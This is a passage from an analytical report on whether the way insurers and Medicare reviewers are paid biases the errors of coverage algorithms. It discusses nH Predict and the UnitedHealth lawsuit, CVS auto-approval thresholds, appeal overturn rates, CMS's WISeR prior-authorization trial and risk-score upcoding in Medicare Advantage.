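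Disabled patients do not always fare worse under capitation. Layton and colleagues found that Texas's fee-for-service Medicaid programme had limited disabled adults to three prescriptions a month. When the state moved them into capitated plans and relaxed the limit, they used more insulin, antipsychotics and antidepressants and had fewer avoidable hospital stays. Spending rose by 12 percent. Under the old system, doctors had an incentive to do more, but the state had a budget to protect, and its prescription limit overrode that incentive. The care patients receive depends more on the incentives of whoever controls the decision than on the name of the payment scheme.

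California also moved disabled Medicaid members into private plans, and other researchers estimated that their mortality rose by about 12 percent, with most of the increase among the sickest. Some studies find serious harm and others find none, and Shepard and Wallace note that differences between states and populations do not easily explain why.

A plan can also lose money by serving very ill people well. Layton and colleagues describe a Medicaid plan in New York State that added a world-famous cancer hospital to its network. The plan's market share rose by 50 percent among people with cancer and stayed the same among everyone else. The plan could not charge more to cover the cost, and it dropped the hospital after a year. Its members with cancer lost access to specialist care without anyone refusing a request, so a count of refusals would not include them.

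## Whom do the errors of insurers' coverage algorithms favour?

Many insurers that receive a fixed sum per member now use software to help decide whose care to approve, refuse or end. If this payment model affects the software's errors as predicted, they should lean toward providing too little care, which saves the insurer money. Most of the public evidence concerns Medicare Advantage plans and post-acute care, which patients receive after leaving hospital. It comes from a lawsuit, a Senate investigation and federal reviews, and the parties dispute much of it.

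Insurers can save a lot on post-acute care. In 2023, original Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term acute care hospital, which treats people with several serious conditions. It paid $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation, which provides intensive therapy after a stroke or brain injury, and $16,000 for a skilled nursing facility, which provides short-term nursing and therapy. These figures come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) by the health research organisation KFF. Thirty days of nursing visits at home cost about $1,900 in 2022, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

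### What nH Predict forecasts

The best-known coverage algorithm is nH Predict. It belongs to naviHealth, which manages post-acute care for several Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth Group bought naviHealth in 2020. Patients who lost coverage have sued both companies. The companies' fullest reply is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026).

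UnitedHealth says nH Predict estimates how long a patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility, how much function the patient will regain, and what help the patient will need afterwards. Its data come only from earlier stays in such facilities. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients allege that it compares a person's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million others. Either way, records of past stays don't show how long people needed to stay. If insurers had ended some of those stays too early, the model would have learned that short stays are normal.

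UnitedHealth says that a care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, uses the forecast to help decide when to review whether the patient still needs the facility. The coordinator then collects the patient's records and either extends coverage or refers the case to a medical director, who is a physician. Of the two, only the medical director can refuse care, and UnitedHealth says its directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and don't rely on nH Predict. About 1,500 coordinators and 122 medical directors do this work, though the directors also review requests for admission.

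The patients allege that the forecast in effect decides when coverage ends. Citing reporting by the health news outlet STAT, they say managers set a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the forecast and disciplined or dismissed staff who departed from it. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours, so staff could hardly meet the target for every patient without following the software. A target for the average stay would leave them more freedom. UnitedHealth denies using the software to refuse care. It agreed to hand over its criteria for evaluating medical directors but objected to producing employees' pay and disciplinary records, which could help settle the dispute.

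Senate investigators found a naviHealth document that appears to forecast 16.6 days of care for a patient who entered a facility in June 2019. The patient's lawyer says naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. The timing fits the patients' account, but it also fits UnitedHealth's, because a review scheduled around the forecast could lead a conscientious doctor to refuse coverage on the same day. Data on how often these reviews end with an extension would be more informative.

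The two sides also disagree about whether nH Predict influenced admissions. A January 2022 presentation described coordinators using it "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement". UnitedHealth told the investigators that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the software decided admissions. In its 2026 filing, the company said coordinators had not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests that some had before then.

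### Refusals at the three largest insurers

The Senate investigators obtained figures that insurers don't have to publish. The table shows the share of requests for admission that each company initially refused.

| Insurer and type of facility | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare: skilled nursing | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| UnitedHealthcare: inpatient rehabilitation | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
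| UnitedHealthcare: long-term hospital | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |
| Humana: skilled nursing | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| Humana: inpatient rehabilitation | 55.4% | 42.3% | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| Humana: long-term hospital | 57.3% | 39.9% | 49.5% | 61.4% |
| CVS: skilled nursing | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |
| CVS: inpatient rehabilitation | 39.3% | 37.9% | 45.9% | 48.1% |
| CVS: long-term hospital | 61.7% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 72.5% |

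UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, refused about 3,000 requests for skilled nursing in 2019 and 34,000 in 2022. Its refusal rate for all types of care hardly changed, so the increase did not show in the published total. During these years the company gave naviHealth more of the work and tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. According to minutes of an internal meeting, the test led to faster reviews and more refusals, and the company attributed the extra refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If so, the model helped to correct over-provision errors. The investigators used refusal rates and company documents and did not assess what individual patients needed, so they couldn't show whether the extra refusals were wrong.

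The table is only weak evidence against nH Predict itself. UnitedHealthcare's refusals also rose steeply for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where the company says it does not use the software. Humana had worked with naviHealth since 2017 but refused a smaller share of skilled nursing requests in 2022 than in 2019. The timing is also unclear, because the investigators call 2022 naviHealth's first full year of managing this care for UnitedHealthcare, while UnitedHealth says naviHealth began some of the work in July 2019.

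Humana's refusal rate for care in long-term hospitals rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions in which the company described such care as a "high-cost intervention". The investigators found no evidence of how far predictive software was involved. Part of the rise was probably a return to normal, because Humana had relaxed some of its requirements during the pandemic. Still, the training sessions show that an insurer can pass on its concern about costs without an algorithm.

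At CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, the refusal rate for skilled nursing barely changed, but requests rose by 62 percent, so refusals increased from about 22,000 to 37,000. Membership grew by roughly 40 percent over the same period, which explains much but not all of the increase.

In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) argued that the problem had persisted or grown worse. The company refused 12.9 percent of requests for skilled nursing in June 2024. Humana refused 13.5 percent, more than twice its 2022 rate, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. But UnitedHealthcare's refusal rates for the two more expensive kinds of care had fallen since 2022, to 66 percent for rehabilitation and 71 percent for long-term hospitals,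 according to figures in Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

### What CVS counted as a mistake

The documents from CVS give a good indication of what the company wanted its software to achieve, which refusal rates can't show. In 2019 CVS tested a model that predicted whether the company would approve a request for an inpatient stay. CVS had trained the model on its own past requests, so the model learned what the company tended to approve rather than what patients needed. The model could approve a request automatically or leave it to a person. CVS called an automatic approval a "mistake" if its staff thought the company should have refused the request.

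CVS compared two settings on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests. The "Maximize savings" setting had a mistake rate of 1.5 percent and saved about $3.6 million overall, while "Maximize auto-approvals" had a mistake rate of 2.1 percent and lost more than $400,000. CVS told the investigators that it came to focus on the first setting, though it kept trying to approve more cases automatically.

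The "Maximize savings" rule resembles the threshold formula, but without the patient. Suppose an automatic approval saves s in staff time, a mistaken one costs c, and p is the probability that staff would have approved the request. Automatic approval then pays when s > (1 − p)c, or

p > 1 − s/c

CVS later estimated that it could save up to $13.3 million by approving 174,000 inpatient requests automatically, or about $76 per request. For a skilled nursing stay costing $14,650, the Senate report's average for 2022, the formula gives a threshold of 99.5 percent, and for a service costing $500, it gives 85 percent. The threshold for automatic approval therefore rises with the cost of care. Consistent with this, CVS staff suggested automatic approval for 12.2 percent of Medicare Advantage inpatient requests overall but only 2 percent of post-acute requests.

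A request sent to a person could still be approved, and CVS says that its technology could not issue final refusals. CVS first used the model in May 2023, and then only for skilled nursing. But the calculation counted the cost of approving too much care and ignored the harm of delaying or refusing care that someone needed. CVS also estimated that 225,000 refusals of inpatient care had saved it $2.5 billion, nearly 190 times the most it expected to save from automatic approvals. It shelved a plan to require prior authorization less often because the lost savings were "too large to move forward".

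### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The patients' case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. In February 2025, Judge Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the Medicare Act overrides them. He let the patients pursue claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court doesn't have to decide whether anyone needed more care, so a victory for the patients wouldn't show whom the errors favour.

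In early 2026 the patients were seeking documents about the design of nH Predict, the purchase of naviHealth and the companies' profits. UnitedHealth objected that these were irrelevant to a narrow contract dispute, and argued that maximising profit is normal business, not evidence of bad faith. The court issued a discovery order in March 2026. Potter (2026), a former insurance executive, wrote in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that the case had forced the company to turn over internal information.

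UnitedHealth then asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The patients opposed this in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), arguing that UnitedHealth had known for years that they wanted compensation for overpaying for their insurance. When they filed it in August, expert reports and the request to represent all affected members were still to come, and the court had not ruled on whether nH Predict took the place of doctors.

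A doctor's review may add little scrutiny. In 2023, ProPublica reported that software at the insurer Cigna flagged claims for tests or treatments that did not match its list of accepted diagnoses, and that company doctors then rejected them in batches. Over two months, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's software did not forecast future care, as nH Predict does, but at that speed it was effectively choosing which claims to refuse. Cigna said the process sped up payment and took place after patients had received their care. Policyholders also sued Cigna, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*.

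### The "90% error rate"

The patients suing UnitedHealth allege that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", a figure often repeated in accounts of the case. The figure rests on their belief that insurers or judges reverse over 90 percent of appealed refusals. This overturn rate doesn't measure how far the forecasts are from the number of days patients need, and it doesn't cover refusals that nobody appeals.

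The patients also say that only about 0.2 percent of members appeal, but that figure comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, which are a different kind of insurance. Their two numbers together are almost no help in estimating the error rate. Out of 100,000 refusals, 200 would lead to an appeal and 180 of those appeals would succeed, but any number of the other 99,800 refusals, from none to all, could be wrong.

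### What an overturn rate can tell us

Better figures come from the US health department's inspector general, who examined prior authorization requests that 19 Medicare Advantage companies handled in June 2024. The companies cover about 86 percent of the programme's members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of refusals for skilled nursing, and insurers overturned 95 percent of the appealed refusals.

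Out of 1,000 refusals, that means 180 appeals, of which 171 succeed and 9 fail. Nobody appeals the other 820. If each successful appeal marks an error and each failed appeal a correct refusal, at least 171 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, and as many as 991 were if the insurer was also wrong about everyone who didn't appeal. In general, if a is the share of refusals that people appeal and v is the overturn rate, the error rate lies between av and av + (1 − a).

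The table applies these limits to each type of facility, using KFF's summary of the inspector general's figures.

| Facility | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals overturned | Share of refusals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Skilled nursing | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |

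Skilled nursing has by far the highest overturn rate, but it may not have the most errors. Successful appeals amount to about 21 wrong refusals per 1,000 requests for skilled nursing, compared with 72 for rehabilitation and 84 for long-term hospitals, because insurers refuse requests for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals much more often.

To narrow these ranges, we would need to know who appeals. Patients with a strong case and a determined relative are presumably more likely to do so, in which case the refusals nobody appeals would more often be justified. But very ill people may need care most and be least able to fight for it. Only 13 percent of the refused requests in the inspector general's 2022 sample, appealed or not, met Medicare's rules. In 2021 insurers overturned more than 80 percent of the refusals that people appealed, according to the Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare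 Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. The years and companies differ, but the gap shows that an overturn rate can greatly overstate the error rate.

Even the lower limit assumes that insurers reverse only refusals that were wrong. KFF points out that if an insurer upholds its refusal, an independent reviewer hears the case, and losing there would hurt the plan's star rating, Medicare's public score for quality. The insurer may therefore prefer to give in. AHIP, the insurers' association, says that missing paperwork and other administrative problems explain some refusals. An insurer can also wrongly reject an appeal, so the upper limit isn't certain either. In HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, overturn rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14 to 86 percent across companies. The company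 at 14 percent may have made better initial decisions or been less willing to admit its mistakes.

Insurers could also lower their overturn rates without making fewer errors. In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. They said they wanted to make the correct decision earlier. But if an insurer approved only the patients most likely to appeal, successful appeals would disappear while everyone else's wrongful refusals remained.

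The inspector general found that naviHealth refused 14 percent of requests for skilled nursing, compared with 11 percent when insurers handled requests themselves, and that insurers overturned 97 percent of its refusals on appeal. These were refusals to admit patients, and UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admissions a year earlier, so the 97 percent figure does not confirm the "90% error rate". nH Predict's forecasts matter most for decisions to end a stay, and the senators asked UnitedHealthcare in their letter how many members had appealed those decisions and won.

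A successful appeal doesn't undo all the harm. KFF reports that an initial refusal delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average, and patients often spend that time waiting in a hospital bed.

### Payment or poor forecasting?

A forecast that is right on average should err in both directions, but if an insurer treats it as a maximum, all the errors in coverage favour the insurer. Suppose nH Predict forecasts 17-day stays for 100 people, of whom 50 need 14 days and 50 need 20. If the insurer paid for exactly 17 days in every case, half the patients would get three days too many and half three too few. But if the patients who need 14 days go home on day 14 and coverage for the rest ends on day 17, the only errors left are 50 stays that end three days too soon.

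Evidence that patients often lose coverage too early therefore wouldn't show that anyone had biased the model. Independent doctors could check the forecasts by judging how many days patients needed. Staff records would show whether coordinators extended stays as readily as they shortened them, and whether managers penalised coordinators equally for both.

Auditors would also have to examine approvals. Of every 1,000 requests for skilled nursing, insurers refuse about 120 and approve 880. If 17 percent of the refusals and 3 percent of the approvals were wrong, insurers would wrongly refuse about 20 requests and wrongly approve about 26. The errors would lean slightly toward too much care, even if 95 percent of appeals succeeded. The inspector general's reports on post-acute care count refusals and appeals, so they can't rule this out.

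Some evidence suggests that the way insurers are paid affects which care they refuse. They refuse the most expensive kinds of post-acute care most often, although Medicare also sets stricter conditions for some of these. According to the Medicare Rights Center, the inspector general found that for-profit plans refused skilled nursing more often than non-profit plans, and suggested that financial incentives might be part of the reason. Both kinds of plan receive capitation, so for-profit plans may give less weight to patients' benefit, but the plans could also differ in their members or in the requests they receive.

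The best test would compare an insurer's decisions when it pays for the care with its decisions when someone else does. Many large employers pay their workers' medical claims themselves and hire an insurer only to process them. Emerson (2026) reports in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth* that six employers with such plans are suing UnitedHealth, alleging that it improperly approved claims and charged undisclosed fees. UnitedHealth is therefore accused of approving too much when employers pay and refusing too much when it pays, as the payment explanation predicts.

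These allegations concern different patients and probably different kinds of care, and some evidence from CVS points the other way. According to a chart from its commercial business, refused admissions were the main source of savings on inpatient care across "funding types", which presumably include plans where employers pay. CVS may have had a reason to refuse care in those plans too, since employers also want to spend less. A fair comparison would need similar patients requesting the same kind of care, with the same software and reviewers but different payers.

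## What happens when AI reviewers are paid a share of the spending they prevent?

In the WISeR Model, a six-state trial that began in original Medicare in January 2026, the government pays private companies a share of the average cost of the care they refuse and nothing for the care they approve. This formula is public, whereas Medicare Advantage insurers don't publish how much they gain from a refusal. Those insurers' incentive is also more complicated, because they can lose members and may have to pay later hospital bills. If payment shapes errors as predicted, the WISeR companies should lean toward refusing care that meets Medicare's rules.

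### How WISeR reviews a request

WISeR covers 13 services that the Trump administration considers prone to fraud or misuse, according to Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*. They include epidural steroid injections for back pain, electrical nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for chronic wounds. CMS's reasoning, given in its *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), is that fee-for-service often leads to unnecessary treatment. WISeR therefore gives reviewers a financial reason to refuse treatment that doctors have a financial reason to provide. The two biases may partly offset each other, but they could easily leave some patients with too much care and others with too little.

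About 6.4 million people have original Medicare in the six states, and CMS has assigned one company to each state. Doctors can ask the company for approval in advance, or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company checks the request against Medicare's existing coverage rules and should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient.

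The software can't refuse a request until one of the company's clinicians has reviewed it and confirmed that it fails the coverage rules. The guide requires no such step before an approval, so the software can apparently approve requests alone. Clinicians therefore review the decisions that earn the company money, where a biased system would do the most harm. But they work for that company. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for records about WISeR, also points to research showing that AI recommendations often sway the people who review them.

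The public knows little about the software, including what data the companies trained it on. According to GAO, CMS wanted companies that had used such technology for other payers, including Medicare Advantage plans. If a company trained its model on those plans' past decisions, the model may have learned to refuse what they refused.

### What one refusal earns

For each refusal that lasts, CMS pays the company

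regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare has recently paid when a patient in the area had the service. It includes most other items billed the same day, but not the patient's share. The discount is the proportion of claims for that service that Medicare's older contractors in the state refused as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier is 100 percent for a company that earns at least 85 percent of the available quality points, 95 percent for one that earns 60 to 84 percent, and 90 percent for one that earns less.

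With a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 10 percent, a company earns $900 for each lasting refusal. With the worst quality score it earns $810, so it could make up for the largest quality penalty by refusing about 11 percent more requests. The score also covers how quickly the company answers, so one that is fast but often wrong might lose less.

Some reports give a lower share than the 25 percent in version 4.0 of CMS's guide, dated May 2026. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports up to 20 percent, and a consultant quoted by Think Global Health also suggests 20 percent. These figures may describe earlier terms, since CMS amended the payment rules in December 2025.

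CMS applies the discount because the older contractors already prevented some spending, and the new companies deserve no credit for that. But the discount only makes each refusal a little less profitable. If a company reviews 1,000 requests and refuses the same 100 that the older contractors would have refused, it still earns $90,000 without saving Medicare anything extra.

The threshold formula gives an idea of how strong the incentive is. Suppose the $4,000 procedure does $9,000 of good for a patient who needs it and $1,000 of harm to one who doesn't. Approving it is then efficient when the chance of need is above 0.50. The table shows the thresholds that reviewers would use, depending on the weight they place on patient benefit (α). It ignores the cost of reviewing and the chance that someone reverses a refusal.

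| Reviewer | What an approval costs the reviewer | Threshold at α = 0.5 | Threshold at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor paid for the cost of reviewing | $0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| WISeR company | $900 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Insurer under capitation | $4,000 | 0.90 | Never approves |

A company paid 25 percent of the spending it prevents has much less reason to refuse than an insurer that pays the whole bill. At α = 0.5, the WISeR company would even approve some procedures that cost more than they are worth. But it may well have a lower α than an insurer, because patients can't leave it for another reviewer and it doesn't pay the hospital if someone gets worse after a refusal. In this example, the company becomes stricter than the efficient threshold once α falls below 0.225, and at 0.1 it gains by refusing everyone.

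CMS has asked the companies only to apply Medicare's coverage rules, not to find the efficient threshold. A company that approved more than those rules allow would also be making errors.

### Taking the payment back

A company loses its payment for a refusal if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the company approves it, or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal. CMS takes back any payment it has already made. There is no fine, so a reversed refusal leaves the company where it would have been if it had approved the request at once, apart from the cost of the extra reviews. Wrongful refusals can therefore still be profitable overall if some are never reversed.

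Suppose a company refuses 100 requests that meet Medicare's rules. Doctors overturn 70 of the refusals, each after one more review that costs the company $60, and the other 30 stand. The company earns $27,000 from those 30 and spends $4,200 on the extra reviews, so it ends up $22,800 better off than if it had approved all 100. Refusing would be unprofitable only if doctors overturned at least 94 of the refusals. By comparison, patients and doctors overturn about 17 percent of Medicare Advantage refusals of skilled nursing. They may well do better under WISeR, since resubmitting is easier than appealing and the doctor's own fee depends on the result.

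The rules make some refusals hard to reverse. Only a rejected claim can be appealed, so a doctor who wants to appeal has to treat the patient without approval, send Medicare a bill that it will reject, and then contest the rejection. If the patient goes without the treatment, there is no claim to appeal, and only a resubmission can cancel the company's payment. A request made more than 120 days after the first decision counts as a new request. On a plain reading of the guide, approving it would not cancel the payment for the earlier refusal, and refusing it could earn the company a second payment.

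CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* responds to such concerns. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like and can ask to discuss it with a clinician each time. The company pays for every review but is paid only once per patient for a given service, however many times the doctor resubmits. CMS argues that this encourages companies to decide correctly the first time.

That argument has some force when doctors keep resubmitting. At $60 a review, 15 resubmissions would use up the whole $900. But a doctor who gives up after the first refusal costs the company nothing more, and the deterrent weakens as AI makes reviews cheaper.

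CMS also audits the companies' decisions. If it finds poor performance, it can demand a corrective plan, withhold payment or expel a company from WISeR. Expulsion could easily outweigh the gain from wrongful refusals. If a company expected to earn another $10 million from WISeR, an extra 1% chance of expulsion would cost it $100,000 on average. That is as much as it earns from 111 lasting refusals. How well the threat deters companies depends on whether the audits find wrongful refusals that no doctor has contested, since those are the profitable ones.

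### Late answers in the first three months

The companies began accepting requests on January 5, 2026. Within weeks, CMS was writing to four of the six about problems. The table summarises these letters, which Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* using records that EFF obtained.

| Company and state | Problem that CMS raised | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
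| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took full responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to patients or providers | Blamed technical problems and a late start |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and patterns of refusals that raised questions | None released |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None released |

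None of the released letters were addressed to Cohere Health in Texas or Humata Health in Oklahoma. CMS later made Virtix submit a corrective plan because the company had missed its 72-hour deadlines, according to the law firm Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026).

Delays have been the most common complaint. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks, according to a report by Senator Cantwell's office. Hospitals are not neutral, because they lose income when WISeR delays or prevents a procedure, but CMS confirmed in letters that some companies were badly behind.

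Delays are weak evidence that payment has biased the companies. A company earns nothing from a request it hasn't answered, and lateness lowers its quality score. A rushed launch is the more obvious explanation, since the programme began six months after CMS announced it. Payment may still have played a part, because hiring more reviewers is expensive and a company loses little when patients wait.

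A count of refusals would also leave out much of the burden on patients. Tahir describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who had been driving two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every three months. In February he made the trip and learned that he now needed approval. He had to return about a month later, so he drove ten hours in total for one injection.

### How many requests the companies refused

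The published totals for refusals conflict. EFF, citing a March 30 status report, says two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Terzo gives 5,944 refusals by two companies over three months. Both figures come from the same release of roughly 1,000 pages. They may cover different companies or dates, or count repeated requests differently. EFF's figure is easier to check because EFF cites the page it comes from, but neither is a safe basis for estimating how many patients the companies turned down.

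Repeated requests could make a count of decisions much larger than a count of patients. BBC Science Focus' *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* mentions Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old who had been refused treatment for back pain three times since January. He would add three refusals to a count of decisions but only one person to a count of patients. If the requests were for the same service and close together, the company could receive only one payment.

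According to EFF, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in those months. This high rate doesn't show that the refusals were wrong, because CMS chose these services in the belief that many patients received them unnecessarily. A company can also refuse a request because of technical errors or missing documents, which were presumably common while doctors were learning the system. CMS's letter of March 17 is more troubling, because the agency told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following programme guidance.

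### Two decisions that cost the companies money

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested the rest. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, because CMS had refused to delay the launch. Under the payment formula, a company that approves everything earns nothing.

A company that cared only about income would have preferred to refuse everything, but the rules prevented this by requiring a clinician to review each refusal. Approving everything was the cheapest way to meet the deadline. Innovaccer's plan is therefore better evidence of the clinician rule's value than of the company's motives. The rule made approval the default when the system failed, so at least the resulting errors would not leave patients without care. The plan didn't prevent delays, however. In March,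 medical providers in Ohio complained of long waits for answers from Innovaccer, and one reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number that each request needs.

Virtix also appears to have given up some revenue. CMS requires the companies to exempt doctors from review if they have made at least ten requests and the company has approved at least 90 percent of them. A company can set a lower threshold, and Virtix Health's *WISeR Model* says that the company exempts providers with an approval rate of 80 percent or more.

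Whether this reduced Virtix's profit depends on the cost of a review. Suppose a doctor makes 100 requests, of which Virtix would refuse 20. At $900 each, those refusals are worth $18,000 if none is overturned. Reviewing all 100 requests at $60 each costs $6,000, so exempting this doctor gives up $12,000. If a review cost more than $180, the exemption would save Virtix money. The exemption may also have helped the company catch up on its deadlines. Still, a company that wanted as many refusals as possible would have kept the threshold at 90 percent.

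These exemptions will make later refusal rates harder to interpret. Once the doctors whose requests usually succeed no longer need approval, a larger share of the remaining requests should fail, even if the companies don't change their standard.

### Separating the payment from everything else

WISeR introduced new reviews, new companies, AI software and a new way of paying reviewers at the same time. If fewer patients receive spinal injections in the six states, any of these changes could be the cause. A comparison with similar states outside the trial could show the combined effect of the changes, but not the effect of the payment method alone.

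Comparing the six companies doesn't solve this problem either. They all work under the same formula, so it can't explain why one refuses more requests than another. Each company also has its own state, so differences between companies are mixed up with differences between doctors and patients. CMS could have learned much more by paying some companies a share of savings and others a fixed fee per review, and by assigning requests to them at random.

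CMS has calculated how often its older contractors refused each service in 2025, since it needs these figures for the discount. The figures are an unreliable baseline because, according to GAO, fewer than 1 percent of Medicare claims receive a manual review. A low refusal rate in 2025 could mean that few claims deserved refusal or that reviewers checked very few claims.

The payment formula allows a better test. The benchmark for the same service differs between areas and changes over time, so a refusal earns the company more in some places and periods than in others. If a company refused equally strong requests more often when the benchmark was higher, that would be good evidence that payment was affecting its decisions. Researchers would need medical records to judge how strong the requests were, because areas with high spending may also have more doctors who provide unnecessary treatment.

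### Contractors paid for costs and auditors paid by results

Medicare already pays reviewers under two other rules. One group, the older claims contractors, is paid based on what its reviews cost. These contractors handle prior authorization for a short list of services, including some implanted spinal stimulators. WISeR also covers stimulators, so researchers could compare how reviewers with different incentives decide on similar devices.

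Reviewers who are paid for their costs can still save money. The Federal Register notice announcing WISeR (2025) cites an evaluation of Medicare's prior authorization for repeated ambulance rides, which found no increase in deaths even though some patients' requests were not approved. CMS offers this as evidence that prior authorization can be safe. The finding supports prior authorization in general but not paying reviewers a share of the savings, because the contractors that handled those requests weren't paid that way.

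Medicare's recovery auditors are closer to the WISeR companies. They look for improper payments that Medicare has already made, mostly to hospitals, and keep a percentage of what they recover. Like a WISeR company, an auditor has to give back its fee if the hospital wins an appeal.

Maggie Shi studied these auditors in *Monitoring for Waste* (2024), partly by comparing hospitals on either side of the borders between auditors' regions, where one side sometimes faced much more aggressive auditing than the other. She estimated that every dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing because they expected an audit, not from money the auditors recovered. Shi found no evidence that this harmed patients' health, which suggests that the audits mainly discouraged care of little value.

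Shi's study is the best evidence for paying reviewers by results, because it shows that they can reduce unnecessary care without measurable harm. But it compared more auditing with less, and did not test whether auditors on a fixed fee would have done as well. The auditors also reviewed care after the patient had gone home, so a wrongful refusal cost the hospital money but did not directly deny anyone care. A WISeR company often decides before treatment, so a mistake can leave the patient in pain.

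### WISeR's uncertain future

In May 2026, GAO concluded that the notice creating WISeR was a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. GAO's decision didn't stop the programme, but opponents in Congress tried to. In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have banned federal funding for WISeR. In July, the Senate voted along party lines, 50 to 46, against taking up a resolution to repeal it.

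The House bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left WISeR running. That law expires on December 11, 2026, and Hanson points out that the next spending bill will give opponents another chance to halt the programme. Democrats, who supported the repeal, take control of both chambers on January 3.

If WISeR survives, CMS may extend it to more regions and services. A June 2025 planning document obtained by EFF lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances among the possible additions. The right to resubmit a request without limit would protect patients who need these services less than it protects someone waiting for a routine injection, because some of them could not safely wait for a second decision.

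## Does AI paid by volume or by diagnosis find too much?

The WISeR companies earn money by denying coverage. By contrast, software that suggests a diagnosis, a higher bill or a prescription is usually used by someone who earns money when the suggestion is accepted, so its errors should lean toward overdiagnosis, overbilling and overprescribing. Medicare Advantage insurers are a good test because they profit both from less care and from more recorded diagnoses.

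### What a recorded diagnosis is worth

*The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report by MedPAC, a commission that advises Congress, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with diabetes. Recording that he also had vascular disease would have raised his risk score and added $3,620 to his plan's payment for 2022. Doctors in original Medicare have little financial reason to record the disease, because Medicare mostly pays them for procedures.

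Private plans could have higher risk scores just because sicker people join them. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, avoided this problem by looking at average scores for whole counties. Suppose a county's average risk score is 1.0 and half of its Medicare members move to private plans. If moving doesn't change anyone's score, the county's average stays at 1.0, whoever moves. If the average rises to 1.03 and the county hasn't become sicker, the plans must have raised their members' scores by 6 percent. Geruso and Layton estimated that private plans raised scores by 6 to 16 percent. According to MedPAC's summary of their results, scores grew about 6 percent faster than in original Medicare in a member's first year and about 2 percent faster in the second.

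For 2026, MedPAC projects that Medicare Advantage plans' risk scores will be about 10 percent higher than the same people's scores would be in original Medicare. The law requires CMS to cut all plans' scores by at least 5.9 percent to allow for this, and CMS has never cut them by more than the minimum. The cut leaves scores about 4 percent too high, which costs $22 billion.

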